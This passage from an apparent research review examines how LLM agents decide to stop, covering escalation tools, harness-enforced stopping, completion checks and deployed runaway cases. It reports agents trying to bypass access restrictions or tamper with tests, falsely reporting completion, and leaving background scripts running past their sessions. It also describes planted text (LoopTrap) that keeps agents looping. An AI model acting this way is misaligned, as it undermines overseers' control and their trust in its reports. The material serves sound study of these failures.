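The condition in which the bug is already gone is closest to an overrun after success. Chen and colleagues counted a run as correct if the agent reported that the bug was gone and left the code alone. Only 10.7% of runs were correct, and four of the models hit a limit in 30–55% of their runs. The escalation tool raised the share of correct runs only slightly, to 11.5%.

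### Handing the task back

For barriers that did require outside help, adding the tool and its instruction reduced the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, among pairs in which both runs gathered sufficient evidence. In the same pairs, the average number of calls made after gathering that evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The agents took just as long to gather the evidence, so the change came afterwards. One plausible reason is that a tool called "task_complete" is an odd place to report failure, while a separate tool makes it clear that failure is an acceptable result. Chen and colleagues always added the tool and its instruction together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

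The tool also caused some premature endings. When the sandbox failed for only two calls, ten of 816 runs still escalated, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi. All ten submitted an empty repair and failed the tests. In all ten, the error first appeared in the agent's editing tool. Terra escalated in nine of the 15 runs where the error first appeared there, but in none of the 87 where it first appeared in the command line. Another 14 Terra and Kimi runs met the error in the editor but continued. All of them produced a repair, ten from the command line without using the editor again. Terra may have treated one failing tool as a failure of the whole environment.

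Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness. The monitor detects combinations of observations about the same file, such as a refused edit, a refused permission change and ownership by an administrator. It then adds a message that lists these observations, prompts the agent to review what it can still do, and provides a partly completed escalation form. The agent can still choose to continue.

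On 102 new tasks, escalations under five kinds of barrier rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the barrier and let the agent resume, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Most of the increase in escalations came from source files the agent couldn't write to, where they rose from 4 to 79 out of 102. Escalations fell slightly, from 62 to 59, for lost connections, to which the monitor is designed not to respond.

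Chen and colleagues also tried to show that the monitor does no harm on tasks without a fault, but their results did not establish this. The success rate was 49.0% with the monitor and 50.3% without it, and the range of statistical uncertainty included a loss of more than ten percentage points, beyond the preset limit of three. But the monitor sent no messages in those runs, so it can't have caused the small drop.

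### Attempts to get around the barrier

In some runs, blocked agents tried to bypass access restrictions or interfere with the tests. Chen and colleagues counted these attempts even when the system refused them. Agents made at least one attempt after the evidence was sufficient in 3.89% of the paired runs without the escalation tool and 0.68% of those with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for well over half of the runs without the tool that contained such an attempt.

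Every undesired request under these barriers came after the agent had sufficient evidence, and Chen and colleagues conclude that continuing too long drives this behaviour. The timing is weaker support than it appears, because the evidence is complete after about 7.5 of 80 steps, and about five in six steps in an average run come later. Still, chance alone doesn't explain the pattern. If the requests fell at random, about one in six should have come earlier, but none of the 166 affected runs had one that early.

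A simpler explanation is that an agent has no reason to get around a barrier until it meets one, and by then the evidence is almost complete. For a read-only file system, the first error message is sufficient evidence. In the sqlparse run, according to the case record, the agent first met the barrier at step 12 and had sufficient evidence at step 13. "After sufficient evidence" therefore means little more than "after being blocked". Consistent with this, agents with only the basic tools made no undesired requests in runs with no fault or a temporary one.

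The comparison between models doesn't support the conclusion well either. Haiku used up its steps in 90.4% of blocked runs but made undesired requests in only 0.55%. GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped by itself, yet 4.05% of its runs contained such a request. Persistence gives an agent more opportunities to make undesired requests, but models differ greatly in whether they do so.

It is also unclear how much of the drop in undesired requests with the escalation tool comes from shorter runs. If these requests had fallen only in proportion to the calls after the evidence, about 75 runs would still have contained one, but only 29 did. In the sqlparse run, however, the requests came at steps 69 and 74. If they usually come that late, ending runs earlier would remove a disproportionate share of them.

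### Judging a source useless and querying it again

The log in the repair experiment contained the evidence, but that doesn't prove that the model understood it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked the models directly. Seven agents answered questions using a search tool and could take up to eight actions. In some runs the source had failed, and every search returned a paragraph belonging to a different question. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so the exchange couldn't influence the run.

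The seven agents called a failed source's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five such judgements in a row, five of the agents answered in at most 7% of cases and otherwise kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 of them right from memory. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without help.

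To check whether agents continue because they expect the next search to work, the researchers also asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they answered now or continued. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering now at 595 points, but the model answered at only 32 of them.

To find out what makes agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has received four results. In one history all four were useless, and in the other only the first was useful. An agent that responds to a run of useless results should stop more often in the first history, while an agent that stops after a fixed number of steps should stop equally often in both. The contrast is the probability of stopping in the first history minus the probability in the second, pooled over several steps. A negative value doesn't necessarily mean the agent's behavior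 is irrational, since an agent that found something useful earlier has more reason to answer.

They then changed what the agent was told, or what the harness did. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with success averaged over six patterns of failure and recovery:

| Condition | Contrast | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | −0.06 | 44.8% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% |
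| Permission, plus a stated budget and a step counter | −0.20 | 46.4% |
| Permission, plus the stopping rule in words | −0.18 | 43.9% |
| Running count of useless results shown | −0.15 | 42.6% |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | 47.4% |

Permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but regardless of the evidence. In 55% of cases where the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before receiving any real result. Permission hardly changed the behavior of the other two small models.

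When given a stated budget, the three small models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget from eight to sixteen actions, these models moved their answers to the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls to a failed source, without getting more answers right.

The written rule was to answer after five useless results in a row, and two of the four open models partly followed it. When the harness enforced the same rule by allowing the agent only to answer, success rates rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for all four models and for Haiku, and the stopping point didn't change when the budget doubled. The positive contrast in this condition is expected because the rule produces it by design.

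The enforced rule isn't always the best choice. Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to answer too early, reached 32.8% with the stated budget, 23.7% with the enforced rule, and 37.5% with both. The number five also suits this experiment, in which sources recovered after at most three failures, but a real source might need longer.

### Declining a task partway through

With some tasks, it becomes clear that the agent shouldn't proceed only after it has started. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks, with the two versions in each pair differing in a single detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for example because two records contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

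The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind. On average, models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should decline. Models that solved the first version of a pair were no more likely to handle the second correctly, so the two skills seem largely independent.

Ninety-seven of the pairs test stopping in the narrower sense, because the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these pairs, the agent went ahead after receiving the decisive information. The other 26% were failures to look rather than failures to stop, because the agent never saw that information.

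The benchmark also counts it as a failure when an agent withholds an action without telling the user that it is declining. This happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined. In 2.6% of runs, the agent made the worse mistake of taking the action and then writing as if it hadn't.

Newer models still make this kind of error. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes a data-analysis case in which a failed check should have ended the work. All 13 agents calculated the check correctly and reported that it had failed, but then ran 3 to 32 unnecessary analyses. When explicitly told they could stop, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did. Claude Opus 5 cut its extra analyses from 8 to 1, while GLM-5.3 increased them from 8 to 12. These results come from one case with one attempt per agent, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

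### Stops that ignore the evidence

Agents can also stop without good reason. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examined long tasks in which an agent can submit its work repeatedly and improve its score. On the AutoLab tasks, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically with about two thirds of its budget left. Agents tended to stop just after a submission, whether or not they were still making progress. The last submission was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for earlier submissions in the same runs.

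Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both this study and the repair experiment. On AutoLab, it typically stopped after 21% of its budget, but it used up all its steps in 40.5% of runs when it faced a barrier in a repair task. It therefore can't be classed as simply persistent or quick to give up. Both results make sense if handing in work prompts an agent to stop, because an agent that can't edit the code has nothing worth handing in. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies also differ in tasks and harness.

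These results suggest that recognising grounds to stop and stopping are separate abilities, since each occurs without the other. The search agents recognised that a source was useless but kept querying it, and the AutoLab agents stopped while there was still progress to make. The evidence for recognition is stronger in some studies than in others. Zhang and colleagues elicited a judgement after each result, and the agents in *DMAIC-Bench* wrote the failed check into their own reports. The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show only that the agent had received the information. Some of those agents may have overlooked it and so failed to recognise that they had grounds to stop.

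The right fix depends on whether the agent recognises that it is stuck. If it doesn't, it needs better information. If it does, the running count in the search experiment suggests that more information may not help, and the harness may have to act on the agent's judgement instead.

### Errors in progress reports

Agents often fail to recognize the state of a task too, particularly near its end. Wang and colleagues had agents in a simulated telecom help desk end each message to the customer with a label for the current stage. A program compared each label with the true state of the task.

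GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage in 87–89% of their messages after completion, but in only 6–12% while work was under way. Most of their wrong labels during the work named a stage they had already passed, which gives no reason to stop early. The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern. They were right 74–100% of the time during the work but only 48–64% after completion, when all their wrong labels named an earlier stage. A harness that relied on these models' labels would often let a finished run continue. The GPT-6 Astra figures ignore a formatting error that made all its labels invalid under the strict rules.

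Some of this caution may be sensible. The new models mostly made these errors before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, or when the task ended with a transfer to a human. An agent might reasonably consider such a case still open even though the benchmark counts it as complete.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used scripted conversations. Halfway through a task, they removed the tool for the remaining step and stated that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Some of these models may have meant that they had nothing left to do themselves, which would be true, but a program that reads "completed" can't distinguish that from a finished task.

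In 820 cases where a model had wrongly reported completion, asking it directly about the stage produced the same wrong answer every time. The question worked much better when the model had merely omitted the report.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of ending a run. In the first, the harness read the model's stage labels and ended the run if a label was missing. This method completed 40.8% of tasks. Most of the harm came from missing labels, which ended 22.7% of the runs, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. In the second, the harness let the model continue until it replied without a tool call, which completed 53.8% of tasks. In the third, the harness tracked the state of the task itself. This completed 81.1% of tasks when the harness's message to the model also authorised default values for missing details, but only 40.8% without that authorisation, the same as the first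 method.

### What the agent reads

An agent judges its progress from its conversation, which includes web pages and documents that other people wrote. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this by planting text that encourages the agent to continue. They ran agents built on eight models through 60 tasks, with ten kinds of planted text and five repetitions each.

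With the planted text, the agents took an average of 2.33 times as many steps as they did without it. Model averages ranged from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o-mini. The effect was smaller on mathematical tasks than on open-ended research, probably because an agent can check a calculation but has no clear test of whether it has read enough about a historical question. Adapting the text to each model and task raised the overall average to 3.57 times.

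The experiment shows that an agent's decision to stop depends on what it reads, but doesn't fully show why. Some of the planted texts assigned extra work, so an agent may have continued because it was following an instruction rather than because it misjudged its progress. The tools were simulated and returned generated replies instead of real web pages. This makes it easier to compare runs with and without the planted text, but the factor could be different on the open web, where an agent can find something that settles the question.

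This can happen without an attacker. In the ribbon conversation, the harness itself sent the text telling the model to continue. Computer programs can also give a misleading impression of progress. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users, describes an agent that had to create a new sheet in Excel. It created the sheet but didn't signal that it was done, and kept using the same control, which created more sheets. Among attempts that completed only part of a command, 19.1% involved stopping too early, continuing without effect or repeating an action.

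### From single agents to teams

Nearly all of these experiments use a single agent. A worker in a team can also overrun on an impossible subtask, and an orchestrator that needs its reply then has to wait.

The rates for single agents can't be applied directly to teams, though. If a third of blocked agents use up their budget, the estimate that at least one of three blocked workers will do so in 70% of cases (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70) assumes that the workers fail independently and are equally likely to fail. In the repair experiment, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the model, so at least one of three workers would almost always overrun if all three were Haiku, and almost never if all three were GPT-5.6 Terra.

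Handing a task back may also work differently in a team, because the request may go to an orchestrator instead of a person. Like the harness monitor, the orchestrator could notice a barrier that the worker ignores, but it could also tell the worker to try again. The outcome would depend largely on what the worker reports. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate the escalation requests. Almost all of them clearly described the barrier, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done. An agent that takes over with such a report might repeat finished work.

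The false completion reports are probably the most relevant result for teams of agents, since "another system will handle it" describes ordinary delegation. If a worker reports "completed" when it has only passed a step on, an orchestrator may end the run with that step still open. Wang and colleagues tested one model at a time in scripted conversations, so their results don't show whether an orchestrator would detect the false report.

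Other stopping errors can occur only in groups of agents. In 55% of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues labelled as premature consensus, agents agreed because others agreed, which was the most common form of the error. An agent that reliably stops at the right time alone could still make this mistake in a group.

*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) tested stopping rules in a multi-agent system that checks research claims, with 40 runs for each rule. Stopping when the agents' conclusions no longer changed left more than 30% of the claims unresolved in 77.5% of runs. Always running three rounds did no better, at 85.0%, and took more than twice as many model calls. But in 36 of the 40 runs under the first rule, the simulated reply to the agents' questions contained nothing new, so another round had little chance of resolving anything. The test therefore shows that extra rounds are wasteful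 when no new information arrives, but it doesn't show whether the first rule would stop at the right time when new information does arrive.

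## Experiments that change who or what ends a run

In the search experiment, agents that kept querying a useless source did better once the harness made them answer. Other researchers have gone further and moved the decision to stop from the agent doing the work to a designated agent, a program that checks for evidence of completion, or fixed code that controls the whole process.

### Senior agents with the last word

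Cemri and colleagues redesigned two of the teams in their 2025 failure study, both running on models of the GPT-4 generation. In ChatDev, the product chief sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early, so the first redesign let only the senior agent in a conversation end it. The success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% on 32 programming tasks, ranging from a chess game to a body-mass calculator.

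The second redesign turned ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases into a loop. The agents kept revising until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied all reviews, or until they reached a maximum number of rounds. The success rate was 40.6%.

These percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks. The second redesign may have solved the original team's eight tasks and five more. In that case, if chance alone decided which version solved each of those five, the same version would solve all five one time in 16. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the original team already scored 89.6%, and the redesigns scored 90.3% and 91.5%.

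The redesigns also changed more than the stopping rule. The first gave every role a new prompt, and the tester's prompt now required checks of edge cases. The published prompts give the chief executive authority to end conversations but don't forbid other roles from ending them. The second redesign gave the team extra rounds of revision, which could improve results no matter who ends the run. Cemri and colleagues credit the 9.4-point gain to the chief executive's final say in one place and to better role descriptions in another. A fairer test of the chief technology officer's authority would compare it with a plain counter that allows the same number of rounds.

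### A verifier for mathematics problems

Cemri and colleagues tested a redesign of AG2's mathematics team, whose original stop signal was a boxed answer. The new team had a problem solver without tools, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. Cemri and colleagues also tested the original team with a better prompt, which did not change how a run ended. They ran each version six times on 200 problems.

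| Version | Correct with GPT-4 | Correct with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompt, same way of ending | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three roles, verifier ends the run | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The verifier's gain with GPT-4 could easily be chance (p = 0.4), while the gain with GPT-4o was statistically significant (p = 0.03). But the better prompt did at least as well with both models, so a new stopping rule isn't needed to explain the gain with GPT-4o. Both redesigns also let the agents answer "None" when a problem lacks data, so some of the improvement may come from problems like the one about the ribbon.

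In one published conversation, the agents were asked how many times Sara must mow the lawn, at $10 each time, to earn the $170 she still needs for a jacket and shoes. The solver answered 17. The verifier then called on the coder, whose program also gave 17, and ended the run. The two answers were not fully independent, because the coder had written in advance that the result should be 17, "confirming" the solver. The program also rounded down, so if Sara had needed $175, it would have returned 17 instead of 18.

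Letting an agent end other agents' runs can also cause runs to stop too early. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) describes a module that uses the same model as the working agent and regularly decides whether that agent should exit. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested such modules on recorded runs in simulated environments. In this role, ordinary language models removed many redundant steps but often cut off useful progress. Diffusion models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word, removed fewer steps and lost less progress.

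### Evidence before the run may end

A program can require evidence that the work is complete before it ends a run. Deng (2026) built such a harness in *Goal-Autopilot*. Before the work starts, a model divides the goal into stages and gives each stage an executable check, such as a test command. The harness then calls the agent for one piece of work at a time and runs the check for the current stage. If the check fails, the agent may retry up to a limit, after which the harness records a stall. The harness declares success only if every check on the way has run and passed.

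Deng proves that this harness never declares success falsely if three conditions hold:

- A check passes only when its stage really is complete.
- No route to "done" bypasses the checks.
- The stages together cover the whole goal.

The second condition ensures that a declared success means all the checks passed. The first condition then implies that all the stages are complete, and the third implies that the goal is complete too. The proof does not depend on the agent's confidence.

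The third condition is the hardest to meet because a model writes the plan. In one failure, the goal specified a file called `hello.py`, but the plan checked for `hellopy.py`. In another, the goal listed several kinds of unsafe file path that the program had to reject, and the plan reduced them to a single test. The agent passed the plan's checks, and the harness reported success. Deng added a short script that compares the plan with the goal's wording, and it caught all three known failures of this type.

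In the main experiment, three models attempted 70 programming tasks five times each. Deng's harness falsely declared success in 0.95% of runs. The rate was 8.10% for Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its own attempts, and 25.05% for StateFlow, which organises work into stages but doesn't require a check to be run. On the 50 tasks that involved repairing real software, the rate was 0.67% for Deng's harness and 33.7% for StateFlow.

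Most of this difference comes from the strongest model. The two weaker models made false claims in only 4–7% of their StateFlow runs, which implies a rate of nearly two thirds for the strongest. The strongest model also produced all ten false successes under Deng's harness.

A harness that never declared success would have a false-success rate of zero, so that rate has to be read alongside the amount of finished work. In a pilot with four small tasks, Deng's harness produced four correct programs but declared only two finished, because the 15-minute deadline expired before it had run the final check on the others. An ordinary agent using the same model finished all four and correctly reported success, so the harness's evidence requirement prevented no errors in this pilot.

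The benefit is easier to see on long tasks with many similar parts. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in 21 cells with the host cities of three machine-learning conferences from 2013 to 2019. The agent reported that it was done after filling eight cells. An auditor rechecked the cells, rejected the report and kept the task open until all 21 had a city. Without the auditor, the agent left many cells blank and used up its steps.

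### A certificate for an answer

Tasks that end in an answer instead of a file need a different kind of evidence. The agent can submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to entries in the log. A fixed program then checks the certificate against a task contract, which lists what the answer must contain and which evidence counts.

Suppose a user asks how much a company spent on printer paper in March. The contract requires a total in dollars, calculated from all the March invoices for paper. The agent finds invoices for $40, $35 and $50 and proposes $125. Its certificate names the three log entries and the operation "add". The program takes four steps:

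1. It checks that the certificate supports every claim the contract requires.
2. It looks up the three entries and confirms that the tools really returned them.
3. It checks that each invoice is for paper and dates from March.
4. It adds the amounts itself and compares the result with $125.

If the $50 invoice dates from April, the third step fails, however certain the agent sounds. The program keeps the run open and returns the reason, so the agent can look for the missing invoice or correct the total to $75.

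The program still relies on the contract and the records. If the contract doesn't mention refunds, an answer that omits them will pass. If the accounting system has the wrong amount, the program will include it in the total. A certificate therefore shows only that the log supports the answer, which may still be false.

### Blocking a false "done" is not enough

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a completion check. Its tasks require a set number of valid items, so a program can count how many remain. The paper compares three harnesses using the same tasks, models and step limits. The first lets the agent stop at any time. The second blocks every attempt to stop before the count is complete. The third also tracks finished and unfinished items and steers the agent towards the next unfinished one.

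In one set of tasks, agents had to make small corrections to data and pass a check on each. They completed none of the tasks under the first two harnesses and 25–50% under the third, depending on the model and the agent software. The check in the second harness turned premature termination into an overrun, because it stopped agents from quitting early but still let them spend the remaining steps on items they had already finished.

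In the other set, agents searched software projects for items that matched a description. The third harness reached 69–78% success and eliminated duplicate submissions. The first harness, running the strongest model, GPT-5.4, reached 30.6% with one type of agent software and 16.7% with the other. The bookkeeping and the completion check together produced these gains, and both depend on a goal that a program can count.

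### When the check is wrong

An evidence check can be faulty, and such faults are hard to notice because the run ends with a success message. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined the checks in their own published catalogue of agent loops and found 47 that could pass without the required work, although all had been through review.

Some checks passed when there was nothing to examine. For example, a check that a document contains no errors may pass if the agent deletes the document. One real check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in a known list of formats, so it missed invented cases in other formats. Other checks relied on a value supplied by the agent they were checking.

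After repairing the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues planted 209 defects, and the checks caught all of them. They then planted defects of a new kind without changing the checks, which accepted 23.3% of them. The first result mainly showed that the repairs worked on the defects that had guided them. The 23.3% figure applies only to this catalogue, but it is a good reason to test checks on errors their designers haven't seen.

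Replacing the program with a model doesn't remove the problem. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The programmed check agreed with people on 113 tasks and the model judge on 95. The program could read the application's exact state, while the model had to infer it from screenshots and the log.

### Fixed code in charge of an investigation

Jha and colleagues moved termination and most of the bookkeeping out of the model. Their original outage-diagnosis agent chose what to examine, remembered its findings and decided when it was finished. In the redesign, fixed code controls the investigation:

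1. The code keeps a list of components to examine, starting with those that raised alerts.
2. It takes one component from the list and gives the model its logs, metrics and messages from neighbouring components.
3. The model labels the component as healthy, a symptom, an origin of the fault or undecided, and can propose other components.
4. If the label has changed, the code informs the neighbours and puts them back on the list.
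5. The code repeats this until the list is empty or the step budget runs out.

The investigation ends when the list is empty, which is this system's version of quiescence. The model never declares it over. Two components could keep changing each other's labels forever, so the code allows each at most five visits and marks a component as undecided if its label changes too often.

In the paper's illustration, a database runs out of memory during a flash sale. The model first labels the database as the cause, and an agent that stopped there would tell the operator to restart it. The code then has the model examine the database again, this time with traffic figures, and the model relabels it as a symptom. The investigation therefore continues back through the other services to the sale that caused the extra traffic.

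Jha and colleagues compared the two designs on 35 outages with three runs each. The scores below combine the share of true causes found with the share of named causes that were correct, and require success in at least two of the three runs.

| Model | Score, original agent | Score, fixed controller | Input tokens, original | Input tokens, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 | 779,000 | 1,837,000 |
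| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 | 230,000 | 1,751,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 | 1,021,000 | 2,641,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 | 5,376,000 | 3,390,000 |

With the controller, the three weaker models read much more and Gemini read less. The weaker models may have been stopping too early and Gemini too late, but token counts alone can't establish this because the redesign also changed how the models received their data.

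Jha and colleagues say that the separation eliminates the Berkeley categories that contain the three stopping errors. They published no failure labels for the redesigned agent, so this claim is untested. The new agent also received preselected events and worked through a map of dependencies one component at a time. Without the messages between components, GPT-5.1 still found the causes reliably in 82.9% of outages, compared with 11.4% for the original agent and 88.6% for the full design. Most of the gain therefore came from the guided search, which includes the stopping rule as one part.

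They also gave the original agent the same procedure as written instructions. Reliable success fell to 2.9% with GPT-5.1 and to zero with Gemini and Kimi, lower than with ordinary instructions. This suggests that the code matters and not just the procedure, but the Gemini result is odd because Gemini found the cause at least once in 71.4% of outages, yet never in at least two of three runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, about nine of the 35 outages should have had at least two successes. A problem with the runs or the scoring may explain part of the drop.

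The controller always ends the run, even if the model has not reached a diagnosis. If the model has not labelled any component as an origin, the controller's final prompt is a request for "the most educated guess", and the code flags the uncertainty to the operator.

### Choosing between the three

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Opposite error it risks | What the designer must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
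| A designated agent | Early endings by other agents | Endless revision if it never approves | Who decides, and roughly what counts as good |
| An evidence check | False reports of completion | Finished or impossible work that stays open | Conditions that a program can test |
| Fixed control code | Lost bookkeeping, skipped steps and endless revisits | Ending by rule with the work undone | The procedure, and when nothing remains to do |

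A designated agent causes overruns if it is strict and the team needs its approval to stop, and premature termination if it is hasty and can end a run early. Of the three, only a designated agent is readily usable for a task such as writing a persuasive essay, where nobody can list the tests of success beforehand. But its judgement can fail in the same way as that of the agent it supervises.

An evidence check depends most on a goal that someone can specify in advance. It also needs to give agents a way to report that a task is impossible, like the escalation tool in the repair experiment. *VReAct* (2026) reports a small pilot of 47 runs on five questions, in which no run ended by a decision until the researchers added a verification layer. With the layer, every run ended in an accepted answer or a reasoned refusal. The layer came with other safeguards, so the pilot can't show which part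 was responsible.

Fixed code can work without knowing what the right answer looks like, as in the outage investigations, but it needs a procedure that fits the task. When Wang and colleagues had the harness end runs when progress labels were missing, it usually stopped them while the agent was still clarifying details with the customer. The harness never rejected a run in which both required steps were complete, so all the harm came from stopping runs that were unfinished.

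Developers can combine the remedies by requiring both a model judge and a programmed check to approve the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this pair can't accept more bad work than the check alone, because the judge can only add rejections. Those added rejections also make overruns more likely.

Rejections that send work back to an earlier agent for repair also need a shared limit. Suppose a writer may make three attempts and a reviewer two, and each repair restores both allowances. If the whole team is limited to four repairs, the worst case is (4 + 1) × (3 + 2) = 25 attempts. If each agent has its own repair allowance instead, the two agents can keep restoring each other's allowances indefinitely.

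## Runaway agents in deployed systems

A benchmark run ends within hours, but a deployed agent may run for weeks with access to real accounts. Reports from deployed systems can show that an agent failed to stop, and sometimes how, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the similar agents that stopped as they should. First accounts can also be wrong about basic facts. For example, the best-documented loop was first reported to have lasted nine days, a figure later revised to about an hour.

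### Agents that stay on

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report that loop in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a scheduler. Each agent had an owner with administrative control and its own virtual machine, which ran day and night. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. People other than the owner could talk to them on the chat service Discord, although OpenClaw's security recommendations advise against giving untrusted people such access. The agents used real tools in a laboratory setting, so the study falls between an experiment and a commercial deployment.

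It is harder to say when a run ends for agents like these. An agent's loop ends when it replies, but the harness starts a new one when the next message arrives. By default, the harness also wakes the agent every 30 minutes for a "heartbeat", in which the agent goes through a checklist and sends a fixed reply if nothing needs attention. The agent can also schedule further cron jobs. Each loop can end properly while the activity as a whole continues indefinitely, and a turn limit on each loop doesn't prevent that.

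One agent's owner gave it a routine instruction to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a missing termination condition. They first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Under this final rule, the agent doesn't have to remember what it has done, because the mailbox records which emails are unread.

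For the most part, though, the agents did too little on their own. They rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal, and kept asking people for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Technical faults may explain some of this, because before an upgrade during the study, scheduled jobs often failed to run.

### Four attempts to cause a loop

The idea for the loop experiment came from a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

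A researcher who owned neither agent then tried to produce a real loop with Flux and another agent, Ash, both running the open model Kimi K2.5. In the first attempt, the researcher gave Ash a clear stopping condition by asking it to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, declared the file system stable and stopped.

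The second request undermined that condition. Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file for staleness, so every check would change the file it was checking. Ash started two background scripts rather than looping in the conversation. One script monitored the file and the other updated it. Ash then announced "Setup Complete!", although neither script had a stopping condition.

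When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left its two scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version. The search agents similarly failed to act on their own judgement when they called a source useless and then queried it again. Ash's behaviour is easier to defend, because the researcher never said when the monitoring should end, and the request could reasonably be read as asking for a permanent script.

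Scripts like these cost little to run if they only read and write a file, because they don't call a model. But they keep running after the conversation that created them ends. A limit on the agent's turns won't stop them, just as Codex's time limit didn't stop the process that survived a killed command. An owner who sees an idle agent may not know that anything is still running.

In the third attempt, the researcher had Ash contact Flux on Discord to compare notes on recent projects. Flux saw its own earlier messages in the channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly identified the mistake but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

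The fourth attempt used a mutual relay, in which each agent was to respond to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Taken literally, this instruction means the exchange would never end, because every reply calls for another. The researcher opened with a question about how agents coordinate. Ash and Flux turned the conversation into a joint project, designed a coordination protocol and packaged it as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

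### From nine days to one hour

In the first version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that the relay lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens by the time of writing. In the later version, they report that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, until the agents cancelled their relay jobs themselves, and they omit the token figure.

In both versions, the user who kept prompting the agents appears in the earlier false alarm, not in the relay, so this correction does not concern that user. The new duration probably came from checking the paper against the logs. Shapira's project page for *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reproduces an email in which Wendler proposes having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compare the case studies with the recorded conversations.

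The nine days may be the time from the start of the relay to the end of the study, which the project page dates to 17 February. Someone who saw the exchange begin and found a job scheduled to run indefinitely could easily have assumed that it was still going. The first version was also inconsistent, since one passage described the exchange as ongoing and another said the owner intervened after more than a week.

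Even by the original figures, the loop wasn't expensive, since 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour. If those 60,000 tokens include everything the models read and wrote, the whole exchange used about as many as the first ten calls in the earlier example of a search loop without a limit.

The corrected relay isn't a runaway loop in the sense used here, because the agents ended it themselves and the conversation progressed instead of repeating the same steps. It isn't clearly an overrun either, because the instruction never defined a finished state. The agents went against their instructions by stopping, but most owners would be glad they did.

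Two findings still hold after the correction. Someone without authority over either agent could keep both busy for an hour with one instruction, and the agents drifted into work their owner hadn't requested. Agents also left processes running indefinitely in response to ordinary requests, and this finding doesn't depend on how long the relay lasted. We don't know whether a relay would usually end so soon. This one ran around the time of the upgrade that repaired the scheduler, so failed jobs may have affected it.

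### An accounting agent and a $50,000 bill

A much costlier case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Google's security company on what its staff had observed in the field. Pogorelec (2026) uses the case as the headline of *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) summarises the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. Both articles rely on Mandiant, so they do not independently confirm the case, and the affected company is anonymous.

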